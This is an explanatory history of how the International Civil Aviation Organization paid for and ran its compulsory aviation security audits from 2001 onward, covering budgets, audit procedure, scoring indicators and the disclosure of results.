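# How ICAO paid for its aviation security audits after September 2001

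## ICAO and its aviation security work before September 2001

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency in Montreal that sets standards for civil aviation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it began compulsory audits of aviation security in all its member states and asked governments to pay for them with voluntary contributions. Between 2008 and 2011, it moved the cost in steps into its regular budget, which every member must help fund. The use of voluntary money for a compulsory programme seems less odd given ICAO's finances around 2001 and two programmes it was already running. One used donations to help states with aviation security, and the other audited flight safety and had also begun on donations.

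### Who decides what

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, established ICAO. Governments signed it in Chicago in 1944. According to ICAO, it replaced a 1919 treaty that had set the first technical standards for international flying. Every party to the Convention is an ICAO member state, or "Contracting State" in older ICAO papers. ICAO had 185 member states in 1998 and has 193 now.

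All of ICAO's member states sit in the Assembly, which ordinarily meets once every three years, approves the budget and sets the share that each state owes. The Assembly elects the Council, a smaller body, today of 36 states, that works in Montreal between Assemblies. The Council adopts the standards and draws up the budget. The Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Secretary General, runs the programmes, including the audits. Between Assemblies the Council can make small changes to spending. In 2002 it added $1.2 million to the year's appropriations and moved money among programmes, according to ICAO's *Financial Statements for the Financial Period Ending 31 December 2002*. The Council has no power to raise the shares that existing members owe.

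The standards are in annexes to the Convention, one for each subject. A state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38. A state that accepts the standard has to write it into its own law and enforce it on its airports and airlines, because ICAO has no power to do so. In autumn 2001, the Assembly stated in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted at the 33rd Session of the Assembly* that the responsibility for ensuring that government agencies, airports and aircraft operators apply security measures "rests with the Contracting States".

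For aircraft safety, the Convention gives other states some leverage. Under Article 33, they must recognise a foreign certificate of airworthiness only if the requirements behind it at least match ICAO's minimum standards. But a government can hardly tell from outside whether another country's authority applies its own rules, and until the mid-1990s ICAO had no regular way to find out either.

### A flat budget

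The Assembly approves the regular budget for three years at a time, a period that ICAO calls a triennium. Most of the money comes from assessed contributions, the compulsory payments that states owe under an agreed scale. The United States, the largest payer, owed 25 per cent. For 2002 the scale put Japan at 14.58 per cent, Germany at 7.74, France at 5.40, China at 1.25 and India at 0.40. Many members, including Afghanistan and Iceland, owed the minimum of 0.06 per cent, which came to $29,964 in 2002. The same minimum appears in the scale for 2014 to 2016, in ICAO's *Assembly Resolutions in Force* (2014).

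An assessed contribution is a legal obligation, so ICAO records it as income in the year it falls due, whether or not the state has paid. ICAO mostly records voluntary contributions to the trust funds for security and safety audits only when it receives the cash. Help in kind, such as the loan of an expert, is left out of the accounts and appears only as an estimate in the notes. ICAO may not spend one fund's resources on another fund's purposes.

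Around 2001, ICAO had very little money to spare from its compulsory funding, the assessments paid by member states. These came to $49.99 million in 2001 and $49.95 million in 2002. The budget that the Assembly approved in 2001 grew over the following three years, but almost none of the growth came from higher assessments.

| Regular budget, US$ million | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total appropriation | 56.74 | 57.58 | 60.46 |
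| from assessed contributions | 49.94 | 50.33 | 50.50 |
| from miscellaneous income | 4.54 | 4.45 | 4.33 |
| from cash surplus of earlier years | 2.26 | 2.80 | 5.63 |

Total spending was to rise by 6.5 per cent between 2002 and 2004. Assessments were to rise by 1.1 per cent, which is probably a cut after inflation. The budget resolution set no formal ceiling on growth. It drew on the surplus "to minimize the assessments on Contracting States", and disposed of the full $11.7 million held at the start of 2001. By 2004 about 9 per cent of the budget would come from savings that ICAO could spend only once.

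The 2002 accounts also suggest that ICAO had little money to spare for a new programme. Salaries and other staff costs took $45.4 million of the $54.8 million that it spent from the regular budget that year, or 83 per cent. States were $15.2 million behind on their assessments, mostly from earlier years. ICAO's external auditor found that 30 of the 35 states that had agreed with the Council to pay off old debts in instalments were breaking the terms. States paid most of each year's assessments on time (94 per cent in 2002), but ICAO still ended 2002 with a cash deficit of $1.1 million.

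Even just after the attacks, the Assembly looked to unusual parts of this budget for security money. It gave aviation security an extra $770,000 over three years, taken from a gain on the forward purchase of Canadian dollars. It also offered states $1 million in credits from the surplus. States had until 31 December 2001 to ask for their share back or ask for it to go into a new fund for safety projects. If a state did not reply, ICAO would treat its share as a voluntary contribution to aviation security.

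### Security before the attacks

ICAO first took up security in response to hijacking. Its Legal Committee recommended a treaty on crimes aboard aircraft in 1959, and conventions followed in Tokyo in 1963, The Hague in 1970 and Montreal in 1971. These dealt mainly with who may try offenders and when a state must extradite or prosecute them. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the aviation security standards, covers prevention, such as screening passengers and bags and protecting aircraft on the ground. According to the International Peace Institute's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, a short guide to the agency's counter-terrorism role, ICAO widened this work in the 1980s as attacks on aircraft multiplied, and in 1986 it set up a panel of fifteen experts to review the standards. The guide also gives a political reason for the growth. Debate on terrorism in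 the UN General Assembly and Security Council had become so politicised that several governments, including the United States, preferred to take hijackings to a technical agency.

On 21 December 1988 a bomb in a radio cassette player destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. In 1989 the Council created the Aviation Security Trust Fund to give states technical, financial and material help with security. ICAO called the scheme that grew up around the fund the AVSEC (aviation security) Mechanism. The 2002 accounts give the year of the decision but no motive, so the link to Lockerbie is an inference, though a fairly safe one. In June 1989 the Council also adopted a model agreement on security cooperation between states, and in 1991 governments concluded a convention on marking plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. Ten years after the bombing,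 ICAO's journal wrote that it had "galvanized the world to take action". In *Aviation Terrorism*, a doctoral thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, Duchesneau (2015) concludes from a database of attacks that governments have changed the international rules in reaction to particular catastrophes, and the sequence after Lockerbie fits that pattern.

The Mechanism relied on voluntary contributions, which states paid into the trust fund. A donor could earmark its contribution for a stated activity, and ICAO then kept that money in a separate fund. Governments also lent experts and paid air fares for short training missions, help that ICAO valued at $275,000 in 2001. ICAO used its regular budget, to which member states had to contribute, to pay the administrative costs that donors had not covered.

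Before 2001, states could decline both ICAO's security assistance and its technical evaluations. In states that agreed to an evaluation, ICAO experts visited to assess compliance with the standards of Annex 17 and advise on improvements. ICAO later said the evaluations had revealed "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide", but that statement includes no figure. It is also based only on states that volunteered, which may have been more or less compliant than the rest. A government might have volunteered because it knew it needed help, or because it had little to hide. Member states could not learn from the evaluations how secure one another's airports were.

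In its 2001 statement of security policy, the Assembly conceded that some countries, particularly developing ones, still could not fully carry out preventive measures because they lacked funds, staff and equipment, "notwithstanding assistance given". The Mechanism was by then twelve years old. ICAO's list of working papers for the 2001 Assembly includes a report on the Mechanism and its "overall future requirements", dated 29 June, before the attacks. Another paper, dated 24 July, concerned the airport security audits of the European Civil Aviation Conference, a regional body. The idea of auditing airports for security therefore predated the attacks, but no worldwide programme did it.

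### The safety audits as a model

ICAO had such a programme for safety, and it had started in much the same way as the security evaluations. In 1995 some states complained that ICAO had no way to ensure that every member met its duty to supervise the airlines, crews and aircraft under its authority, known as safety oversight. ICAO responded by assessing states that volunteered, and paid for the assessments with voluntary contributions. The assessors covered only three annexes (personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness) and reported only to the state concerned. They made 67 assessments within two years, and ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* records that the results confirmed a worldwide problem.

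In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met to consider those results and made 38 recommendations, including a compulsory audit. They reasoned that if the regular budget paid for the audits and every state had to take part, all would face the same criteria and method. The Assembly agreed on 2 October 1998. FlightGlobal reported that members also wanted the audits used only for safety, because they feared commercial exploitation of the results. On 1 January 1999 ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). Each state had to sign the same memorandum of understanding without changes. ICAO was to audit every state within three years and then return to check on progress, and a summary of each report now went to every member.

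Assad Kotaite, then president of the Council, told the journalist Warwick that "no-one questioned the budget". It was $5 million for three years and 185 states, or about $27,000 a state, and this low figure may explain the lack of objections.

In its later history of the programme, ICAO wrote that the 1998 Assembly endorsed the audits and provided the necessary funding. The accounts show that donors kept contributing alongside the regular budget from 1999. ICAO had opened a USOAP Fund in 1995 to hold the gifts that paid for the voluntary assessments, and it kept the fund open when the audits became compulsory. From 1999 to the end of 2002, governments gave money to the fund for safety oversight posts in the Secretariat, the running of the programme and particular activities. In 2002 the fund had separate accounts for France, Germany and the United States, and a general one. States also supplied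 experts and air fares, worth $395,000 in 2001 and $103,500 in 2002. For some follow-up work, the Council authorised $425,000 from a special account that held old debts states had finally paid. ICAO had spent $125,374 of this by the end of 2002.

The regular budget contributed roughly $1 million a year to USOAP for 2002 to 2004. The Assembly also assigned the programme $3.9 million of the one-off cash surplus over the same three years, to continue the existing audits and extend them to air traffic services and aerodromes. More than half of the $6.9 million it appropriated for the audits in that triennium therefore came from the surplus. The Assembly knew this arrangement was temporary, and in 2001 it asked the Council to phase all of the programme's activities into the regular budget "in due course". When ICAO reported to the next Assembly in 2004, five years after the programme's launch,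 long-term funding was still at the proposal stage.

ICAO had therefore made USOAP audits mandatory well before it settled how to pay for them. Flight International reported that member states occasionally refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to recognise ICAO's mandate to audit them. But by September 2001 ICAO had carried out initial audits of almost all its members, and had a working method and a standard agreement that it could adapt. A working paper of 28 September 2001, written while the Assembly was in session, called for security audits "on the same lines as the safety audits being conducted".

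## From the attacks to an adopted plan, September 2001 to June 2002

ICAO's 33rd Assembly opened in Montreal on 25 September 2001, two weeks after the attacks. The timing was a coincidence, as this was an ordinary session whose business included the budget for 2002 to 2004. The Secretariat had spent the two weeks writing a long paper on the new threat, with proposals for a new security programme, according to a speech its Secretary General gave on 19 October (ICAO, 2001). Others wrote papers too, and ICAO's list of working papers has twelve on aviation security dated between 21 and 28 September. On 5 October, the last day, with a record 169 states attending, the Assembly adopted Resolution A33-1, a declaration on the use of civil aircraft as weapons.

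### Resolution A33-1

Delegates strongly condemned the attacks but committed ICAO to little. They directed the Council and the Secretary General to "consider the establishment of" a security audit programme (clause 7). Flight International reported the vote just as cautiously and noted that the safety audits would be the model for the programme. Delegates also directed the Council to call a ministerial conference on aviation security, in 2001 if possible (clause 8). The conference's objectives included strengthening ICAO's role in auditing and finding money for its security work.

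In Clause 6, the Assembly urged states to give money or staff to the AVSEC Mechanism, the existing voluntary scheme, and called on them to agree on special funding for urgent work. According to UN News' *Members of UN aviation agency consider urging high-level forum on flight security* (2001), both requests were already in the draft delegates were debating in the first week. The Assembly also directed the Council to develop proposals for "a more stable funding" of security. None of this obliged any state to pay. The Assembly did not define "stable", but in his October speech the Secretary General took it to mean that states would increase their voluntary contributions to the Mechanism.

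The security standards changed much faster than the funding. ICAO's panel of security experts met in early November and finished a set of amendments to Annex 17, which the Council adopted in December. *Developments since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004), the Council's progress report to the next Assembly, lists new provisions on domestic flights, cockpit protection, guards on board, threat information and national quality control. Changing a standard costs ICAO little because states, airports and airlines bear most of the cost of meeting it, but to audit 187 member states ICAO would have to pay salaries and air fares itself.

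### The Montreal conference

The ministerial conference met at ICAO's headquarters on 19 and 20 February 2002, a little later than the Assembly had hoped. ICAO announced in *Who is Invited*, a background page for the meeting, that delegates would consider a financial and staffing plan and that it would seek commitments from governments, international organizations and industry.

European governments arrived with a common position. Raymond Benjamin, executive secretary of the European Civil Aviation Conference, told the journalist Learmount that it was "in full agreement with that of the USA". Almost every European state was sending its transport minister, though Britain sent only civil servants. Learmount explained that the ministers' presence mattered because a major aim was to raise $15 million. Benjamin worried about time, since ICAO had about ten months to recruit experts and set up a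 system for certifying auditors. The United States also wanted ICAO to add rules on cockpit protection to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft.

More than 700 people attended the conference, representing 153 states according to the Council's 2004 report or 154 according to the conference declaration. Kotaite (2002), in *Opening Address and Overview*, asked them to pledge voluntary contributions for the next three years "to the extent possible at this time". The timing was poor, since by his figures scheduled airlines had lost more than $10 billion in 2001 and announced some 120,000 layoffs. He also warned delegates against measures that would cost the industry too much, and said civil aviation should not carry an undue burden for the sake of national security.

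ICAO's *AVSEC and future outlook* (2002), a Secretariat paper for a meeting of South American aviation authorities, reproduces the texts the conference adopted. The delegates went well beyond Resolution A33-1 by calling for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits in every member state, beginning in 2003. They also called on the Council to adopt a full Aviation Security Plan of Action by 14 June, the last day of its session, and to start work on it immediately.

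The delegates estimated that the plan needed at least $15.4 million in additional voluntary contributions for 2002 to 2004, and offered this figure as a basis for further study by the Council. States were to commit money, staff or other help, "for the time being on a voluntary basis". The delegates also asked donors to lift the restrictions on their contributions to the Mechanism, so that ICAO could use everything in its trust funds at once. In the declaration, they asked the aviation industry for money too. They asked ICAO to explore whether security charges could recover the cost of its assistance to individual states, but did not suggest this for the audits.

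The first pledges were small. Flight International reported $1 million from the United States and $220,000 from Canada, together about 8 per cent of the $15.4 million. Dobie, writing in the security trade press, put the American pledge at $1.5 million for the first year. Under ICAO's scale of assessments, the United States would owe 25 per cent of the total, or about $1.3 million a year, so either figure was roughly one year's share, while Canada had offered nearly two years' worth of its own share.

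In an editorial, FlightGlobal called the fundraising "a good first test" of whether governments would pay for what they had agreed. It also warned airlines not to assume that the whole $15 million would come from state budgets. But up to July 2004, ICAO recorded income for the plan only from governments and its own funds, not from industry.

Some governments were also less committed to the audits than the declaration suggests. According to Swissinfo's *Aviation ministers take steps to improve airline security*, some were reluctant to let outsiders review their security, even though they had agreed to it in February. Dobie reported that ICAO's experts would still need each state's permission before they came. The planned audits were compulsory, but ICAO could not force states to pay for them or, in practice, to admit its auditors.

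### Thirteen projects

The Council adopted the Plan of Action on 14 June 2002, the deadline the conference had set. The plan had 13 projects and a first budget of $17.116 million for 2002 to 2004. The third project was the audits, called the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP).

| No. | Project | First budget, US$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Development of aviation security material | 1,241,000 | 7.3% |
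| 2 | Training, including certification of auditors | 847,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | Universal Security Audit Programme | 4,169,000 | 24.4% |
| 4 | Project documents, assistance and follow-up | 2,707,000 | 15.8% |
| 5 | Seminars and exercises | 698,000 | 4.1% |
| 6 | Aviation security training centres | 1,193,000 | 7.0% |
| 7 | Aviation security regional officers | 1,929,000 | 11.3% |
| 8 | Other aviation security needs | 1,126,000 | 6.6% |
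| 9 | Facilitation | 386,000 | 2.3% |
| 10 | Other air transport programmes | 383,000 | 2.2% |
| 11 | Air navigation programmes | 1,418,000 | 8.3% |
| 12 | Legal programmes | 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 13 | Administrative and financial support | 770,000 | 4.5% |
| | Total | 17,116,000 | |

Project 9 dealt with facilitation, ICAO's word for getting people and goods through border controls, and included work on machine-readable passports. Under Project 10, ICAO revised its guidance on how airports may charge for security. Project 11 covered security rules in the annexes on aircraft and their operation. Project 12 was a study of whether existing treaties covered suicide attacks and the use of aircraft as weapons.

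Audits therefore made up about a quarter of the plan. Counting all of Project 2 as auditing raises the share to 29 per cent, but this overstates it because the project also paid for ordinary security training. A larger share of the budget than audits received, $7.4 million or 43 per cent, was for training, assistance, seminars, training centres and regional officers (Projects 2 and 4 to 7).

Press reports at the time did not clearly separate the cost of the audits from the cost of the whole plan. Learmount described the $15 million as the sum needed to establish the audit programme, and Dobie gave $17.1 million as the minimum cost of the audits. Agence Europe's *EU insists on how it sees coordination of safety measures* (2002) put the "supervision programme" at $17 million. According to ICAO's breakdown, all three figures were for the whole plan, and the audits were to cost about $1.4 million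 a year.

ICAO later based its requests to states on a total of $15.416 million, 90 per cent of the budget. It probably meant to cover the other $1.7 million with money the Assembly had already found in October 2001, since the extra $770,000 and up to $1 million in unclaimed credits add up to close to that amount.

### Why the money was voluntary

Timing explains much of this. ICAO's list of budget papers dates the draft budget for 2002 to 2004 to 13 July 2001 and the draft scale of assessments to 6 July, both before the attacks. The next ordinary Assembly was due in 2004, and the Council could not raise assessments before then. So when delegates discussed a $17 million plan in February 2002, the compulsory budget was already settled until the end of 2004. Member states could in principle have called an extraordinary Assembly, but that would have been a large undertaking for a sum of this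 size. Kotaite reminded the delegates that states had called one in 1970 to launch the security programme behind Annex 17.

The budget was not quite final when the attacks came, however. The Secretariat issued an addendum to the draft on 21 September, and the budget text was still being revised on 3 October. The Assembly managed to include the $770,000, and the surplus money it gave the safety audits was nearly as large as the first budget for the security audits.

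The audits were not a large expense by ICAO's standards. States' assessments for the three years came to $150.8 million. Funding the audits through assessments would have raised them by less than 3 per cent, or about $2,500 over the three years for a state paying the minimum rate. Funding the whole voluntary appeal this way would have raised them by about 10 per cent.

In October 2001 the Assembly had no audit programme to fund. It had only asked the Council to consider audits, and could hardly appropriate money for something with no design or agreed cost. The Mechanism already had trust funds, donors and a staff. When the conference decided to run the audits under the Mechanism, it also adopted the Mechanism's way of raising money.

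Governments' general reluctance to pay higher assessments must have been a factor too. In his October speech the Secretary General complained that terrorists had all the resources they needed while public administrations had to work with "ZNG budgets". ZNG stands for zero nominal growth, which means a budget stays the same in cash terms and so shrinks with inflation. States' assessments to ICAO were rising only slightly in cash terms.

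The conference texts give some support to the idea that voluntary funding was meant to be temporary. In their recommendations on the audits, delegates asked for larger voluntary contributions until ICAO could seek an allocation in the regular budget, "which should be as soon as possible". They were less definite under the agenda item on finance, where they named two possible sources of stable funding after 2004: higher assessments, or a long-term commitment by all states to make voluntary contributions at a level suggested by the Council. A government that disliked higher assessments could therefore accept both texts without promising to pay them.

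ICAO's Secretariat repeated the bridge argument to South American authorities in its paper for their July 2002 meeting. The paper shows how the Secretariat presented the decision in Latin America, where governments had good reason to welcome a temporary arrangement under which they paid only what they offered, but it is weaker evidence of what those governments thought. The position it attributes to South American delegates at the conference did not concern this arrangement. They argued that states faced different levels of threat and that security measures should match the threat. They also wanted compensation for the cost of any measures that a state outside the region imposed beyond its own borders.

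This objection also applies to funding. FlightGlobal's editorial similarly argued that American and Israeli airlines were the most likely targets, while a poor country whose airline was unlikely to be attacked had little reason to spend money on security. The conference answered that a weakness anywhere "constitute[s] a threat to the entire global system", so every state shared the responsibility. That is a good argument for making every state pay, but because contributions were voluntary, ministers could endorse the principle and leave each government to decide how much to contribute.

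The Council had until 2004 to prepare the next regular budget, for 2005 to 2007, and by then it had a costed plan and a working audit programme, so timing cannot explain its decision on security funding. ICAO reported that the Council considered adding $3 million for security, less than a fifth of the plan's first budget, and concluded that this was "not feasible in the present budgetary circumstances".

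## How a security audit works and who sees the result

ICAO set up an audit unit in July 2002, a month after the Council adopted the Plan of Action, and the unit carried out the first security audit in Uganda that November. The audits began before they were fully funded, and in August 2003 ICAO told aviation officials meeting in Bangkok that it still lacked the money for a full round (ICAO 2003). The unit took most of its method from the safety audits. The main difference was that ICAO gave a security audit report only to the state concerned and sent other members no summary.

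### One audit from start to finish

The first cycle of security audits ran from 2002 to the end of 2007. In each state the auditors looked at how well the government supervised aviation security, and at the measures actually in place at one or more airports. ICAO (2004) described the procedure to the Assembly partway through the cycle and listed the airports its teams had visited. One was Norman Manley International Airport in Kingston, Jamaica. Applying ICAO's standard intervals to that visit gives roughly this timetable:

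| Step | Standard timing | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO sends all members the year's schedule | Yearly, with updates | January 2003 |
| ICAO sends the state a memorandum of understanding and a questionnaire | 4 to 6 months before the visit | March to May 2003 |
| Auditors visit | About 8 days | September 2003 |
| ICAO sends its confidential report | Within 60 days of the visit | By November 2003 |
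| State sends a corrective action plan | Within 60 days of receiving the report | By January 2004 |
| ICAO makes a follow-up visit | 2 years after the audit | About September 2005 |

ICAO's list gives only the month of the visit and shows that Jamaica's plan had arrived by the end of July 2004. The other dates for Jamaica are estimates.

The memorandum of understanding set the terms of the audit, including the deadline for the state's plan. ICAO adapted it for each state from a model the Council had approved. The questionnaire covered the state's laws, policies and procedures. The answers helped ICAO find differences between national rules and Annex 17, and the auditors used them to plan their visit.

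A typical team had four auditors. In more than 90 per cent of states ICAO planned to visit only the main international airport, but in the countries with the most scheduled flights it could visit up to three. In China its auditors went to Beijing, Xi'an and Kunming. ICAO restricts access to its auditors' manual, but the work of American inspectors, who assessed foreign airports against most of the same standards, gives some idea of what an audit involved. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the American inspectors interviewed airport officials, read security documents, walked the grounds to check fences, lighting and locks, and watched staff screen passengers and bags.

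Before leaving, the ICAO team briefed the government on its findings. The written report came within 60 days, or later if it needed translation. The state then had to say how and when it would fix the faults. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026), a training module for government officials, gives a worked example in which an imaginary state, Usapia, has not updated its security rules to match Annex 17. Usapia's plan lists four steps, from consulting the industry to approving the new rules, with a responsible office, a start date and an end date for each.

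ICAO told each state whether its plan was good enough, and sent reminders if no plan came. Two years after the audit, staff from the ICAO regional office usually made the follow-up visit. According to ICAO (2007), these visits were meant to check that the state had carried out its plan and to help it with whatever remained. Until the visit, ICAO had to rely largely on the state's own account of its progress.

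### What "mandatory" meant

In practice ICAO could not audit a state without its cooperation. The government had to sign the memorandum, accept the dates, return the questionnaire and let the team into restricted parts of the airport. ICAO scheduled 25 audits for 2003 but expected to carry out about 20, allowing for states' requests for delay, late paperwork and last-minute practical problems. It could only urge members to keep to the schedule, and the resolution that the Council drafted for the 2007 Assembly also used the word "urge".

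The old evaluations were voluntary, but from 2002 ICAO put every member on its audit schedule, and a government that did not want an audit had to refuse it or keep postponing it. ICAO also told all members which states and airports it had audited, so they could notice if a state was missing from the list for a long time. Most governments accepted the audits, and by the end of July 2007 ICAO had carried out 169 among its 190 members.

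By 2007 ICAO had created an Audit Results Review Board for states with serious shortcomings. Its members, senior Secretariat officials, looked at a state's safety and security records together and coordinated ICAO's response, including assistance, but they could only advise, not punish. The Secretary General chairs the board's present counterpart, the Monitoring and Assistance Review Board. A state comes before it for rejecting or repeatedly postponing audits, sending no corrective action plan, or failing to carry one out. The board can refer a state to the Council for "possible further action", though ICAO does not tell officials what that action might be. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of security audits between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO (2025).

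The power to impose sanctions might help ICAO, though the American experience suggests that it would not ensure that governments cooperate fully. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that assesses foreign airports, also needs the host government's permission. If a government refuses, US authorities can restrict flights between that airport and the United States. Even so, GAO found one country that let TSA inspectors in only for a "visit", kept them from assessing perimeter security and would not accept their results. ICAO has no comparable power over flights, so it depends even more on governments' goodwill.

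### The auditors

An ICAO staff member, on a short or long contract, leads each team. In the first cycle, the other members were generally experts lent by governments for a short period, so a typical team of four had about three people whose salaries ICAO did not pay. This arrangement, which ICAO called "cost-effective", saved ICAO money because governments paid part of the cost of the audits through their own payrolls, on top of any money they gave. The Government of Canada's *International Civil Aviation Organization Universal Security Audit Programme* (2005), a short public note, lists personnel and technical assistance alongside funding among the country's contributions.

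States nominated candidates, and ICAO trained them. It had a two-week course and a one-week conversion course, which was presumably for people with audit experience. Candidates who passed written and oral examinations joined ICAO's roster of certified auditors, which had 60 people from 34 states by the end of 2002 and 128 from 63 states by July 2004. ICAO wanted as wide a geographical spread as it could get. It also expected the experts to take what they had learned back to their own governments, which gave states without much money to donate a way to take part and a reason to do so.

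However, borrowed experts could not replace permanent staff. In August 2003 the audit unit had only three professional staff and was recruiting four team leaders. ICAO warned that any delay in hiring them could disrupt the year's schedule, no matter how many certified auditors governments were willing to lend. In 2006 ICAO put the security and safety audits under one branch in the Secretary General's office so they could share administrative staff, but kept the technical work separate.

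ICAO still uses the roster, which had 143 auditors in early 2025. Candidates now complete on-the-job training after the course, before ICAO certifies them. Certified auditors receive a newsletter twice a year and can attend online sessions in English, French and Spanish. Only the United Kingdom provided staff on long-term loan for the security audits between 2022 and 2024.

### From airport checks to state oversight

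By 2004 ICAO had noticed that problems at airports tended to result from weaknesses in national administration, such as poor training or the lack of a national security programme. An audit team could see during its eight-day visit whether guards were searching bags properly, but whether they would still be doing so a year later depended mostly on the state's own inspectors.

For the second cycle, which ran from January 2008 to June 2013, the Council wanted auditors to concentrate, wherever possible, on each state's ability to oversee its own airports and airlines. A state whose system was sound could have a narrower audit of its national inspection programme, with spot checks at an airport. ICAO could now audit some states more often than others, but it was to audit each one at least once within six years. The Council also extended the audits to the security-related parts of Annex 9, which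 deals with border formalities, so that auditors could check such things as the integrity of travel documents.

ICAO did not audit every state in either cycle. According to ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits*, it left out some states because of the security level the United Nations had assigned them. It referred others to its assistance programme first, because their earlier results or paperwork suggested they needed help more than another audit. This was sensible, but it meant some of the weakest states were probably missing from the results.

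In the European Union, ICAO accepted the European Commission's inspections as a partial substitute for its own visits. The Commission already inspected airports and national authorities under EU law, which covered most of the standards in Annex 17. According to a summary by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, governments faced two monitoring systems with the same aim and broadly the same scope. In September 2008 ICAO and the European Community signed a memorandum to reduce the overlap. The memorandum, included in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 July 2008 on the signing and provisional application* (2009), provides for ICAO to assess the Commission's inspection system where EU law covers the same standards.

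ICAO was to do this mainly from documents, with a visit to Brussels if necessary. The Commission agreed to send its reports on national authorities and the states' action plans. For airports, the memorandum mentions only the status of inspections and the dates of reports and plans. ICAO auditors could occasionally observe an airport inspection, but only if the state concerned explicitly agreed. The arrangement saved effort but made ICAO's judgement depend on someone else's inspections. ICAO continued to audit individual EU members, and its list for 2022 to 2024 includes Estonia, Hungary, Italy and Poland.

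Since 2015 ICAO has used what it calls a continuous monitoring approach to security audits. It chooses which states to audit, and how, partly according to risk, instead of auditing all members in fixed cycles. Its safety audits had changed in a similar way in 2013. Gourdji, an ICAO official, explained the reason to Donoghue (2010), saying that with one full safety audit every six years "our hands were tied", because ICAO could not go back in the meantime. Under the new security approach, ICAO can carry out a full audit, a limited one, or one based on documents without an airport visit. It can also send a short mission to check whether a state has fixed a particularly serious fault.

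ICAO carried out 84 security audits between 2022 and 2024, a rate at which the average member would have one about every seven years, so "continuous" overstates how often they happen. Most of the basic procedure has not changed. According to ICAO's *The Audit Process*, the official notice still goes out four to six months ahead, and the report and the corrective action plan are still due within 60 days each. States now submit detailed compliance checklists as well as a questionnaire, and those that have already signed the memorandum for the new approach don't need to sign it again.

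Some members may have thought the move towards oversight went too far. In 2016 the Assembly asked the Secretariat to review the method so that it would provide reliable information on security measures "on the ground". A state can have good laws and an orderly inspection programme while its guards let people through unchecked, and an audit of the paperwork alone would miss that.

### The critical elements and the two indicators

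ICAO now reduces each audit to two percentages. The sustainability indicator measures how well a state has put in place eight "critical elements" of an oversight system, the parts it needs to keep its security up to standard over time. ICAO's training module gives these scores for its imaginary state:

| No. | Critical element | In plain terms | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary aviation security legislation | A law that provides the legal basis for security | 100 |
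| 2 | Aviation security programmes and regulations | Detailed national rules and plans | 78 |
| 3 | State appropriate authority and its responsibilities | A responsible agency with clear duties and enough resources | 88 |
| 4 | Personnel qualifications and training | Competent officials and inspectors | 79 |
| 5 | Technical guidance, tools and security-critical information | Instructions, risk assessments and equipment specifications | 84 |
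| 6 | Certification and approval obligations | Checks on people and organizations before they do security work | 70 |
| 7 | Quality control obligations | The state's own inspections and tests | 58 |
| 8 | Resolution of security concerns | Getting faults fixed and measures working | 66 |

The indicator is the plain average of the eight scores, here 77.8 per cent. Auditors mark a standard list of questions as satisfactory or not, and each score is essentially the share of relevant questions that the state passes. Because the average gives a good law as much weight as a working inspection programme, Usapia's full marks for legislation help its overall score look respectable despite a score of only 58 for quality control.

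The Annex 17 compliance indicator measures how far the state meets the security standards themselves. ICAO scores groups of standards, such as those on access control, hold baggage, cargo and cyber threats, and gives an overall percentage, which is 78 for Usapia. ICAO rightly calls the figure "indicative", because the auditors may have seen only one airport. ICAO changed the calculation between 2022 and 2024 to reflect states' efforts more accurately, so current scores are not comparable with older ones.

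ICAO also gives each finding a priority, because neither percentage measures how dangerous a particular fault is. A gap in a policy or regulation is usually low priority, while a serious failure in a critical control, such as screening, is very high priority. States should ideally deal with a very high priority finding within 30 days of the closing briefing, before the final report is due.

### Who may see the results

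In the first audit cycle, ICAO kept the report and all related papers under physical controls and released them only to the audited state. Other members learned which states and airports ICAO had audited and could ask those governments for the results. In 2004 the Assembly confirmed strict confidentiality for anything that concerned an individual state. It also urged members to share their results on request, "as appropriate and consistent with their sovereignty". Annex 17 contained similar advice, but as a recommended practice rather than a binding standard, so a government could refuse.

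Members could also see combined statistics for the world and for each region on a secure website. These showed where security was generally weak without identifying individual states. They were useful for planning training, but a government could not use them to decide whether to trust the screening at a particular airport.

The Council made a small exception for states that did not send in a corrective action plan. If a plan was more than 60 days late, ICAO named the state in a letter to all members and on the website. At the end of July 2007 there were seven such states. ICAO disclosed only the missed deadline and nothing about the state's airports, so a state with terrible security was not named if it sent its plan on time.

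In 2007 the Assembly told the Council to consider "a limited level of transparency". ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* says that, as a result, all members can now see two charts for each state audited under continuous monitoring, one on the critical elements and one on compliance with Annex 17. They can also see some information from the second cycle. The charts are on the secure website and not open to the public. The full report remains confidential, and within ICAO only staff who need it may read it.

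The Council went further in February 2010 for the most serious faults, which ICAO calls significant security concerns. ICAO finds one when a state's security authority lets aviation activities continue even though critical controls fall below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Failures in screening passengers and bags, securing cargo and catering, or controlling access to restricted areas can qualify. The ordinary timetable, which allowed up to 120 days for the report and the plan, was too slow for such immediate risks.

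The procedure now works as follows:

1. The team leader identifies a possible concern during the audit, consults the head of ICAO's audit section and tells the state at the closing briefing.
2. A committee at ICAO decides within 15 days whether to confirm it. If it does, ICAO notifies the state in writing.
3. The state has up to 15 days to correct or reduce the problem and report back.
4. If it fails to do so, ICAO tells all other members that the state has an unresolved concern, without giving details.
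5. After three months without a solution, ICAO also posts the area of the audit in which it found the problem.

If the state reports in time that it has fixed the fault, ICAO holds back the notice and sends a mission to check. If the state fixes it later, ICAO removes the notice once the committee has accepted the result of such a mission. Other governments can learn of an immediate danger about a month after an audit, whereas for most of the first cycle they might never have learned of it.

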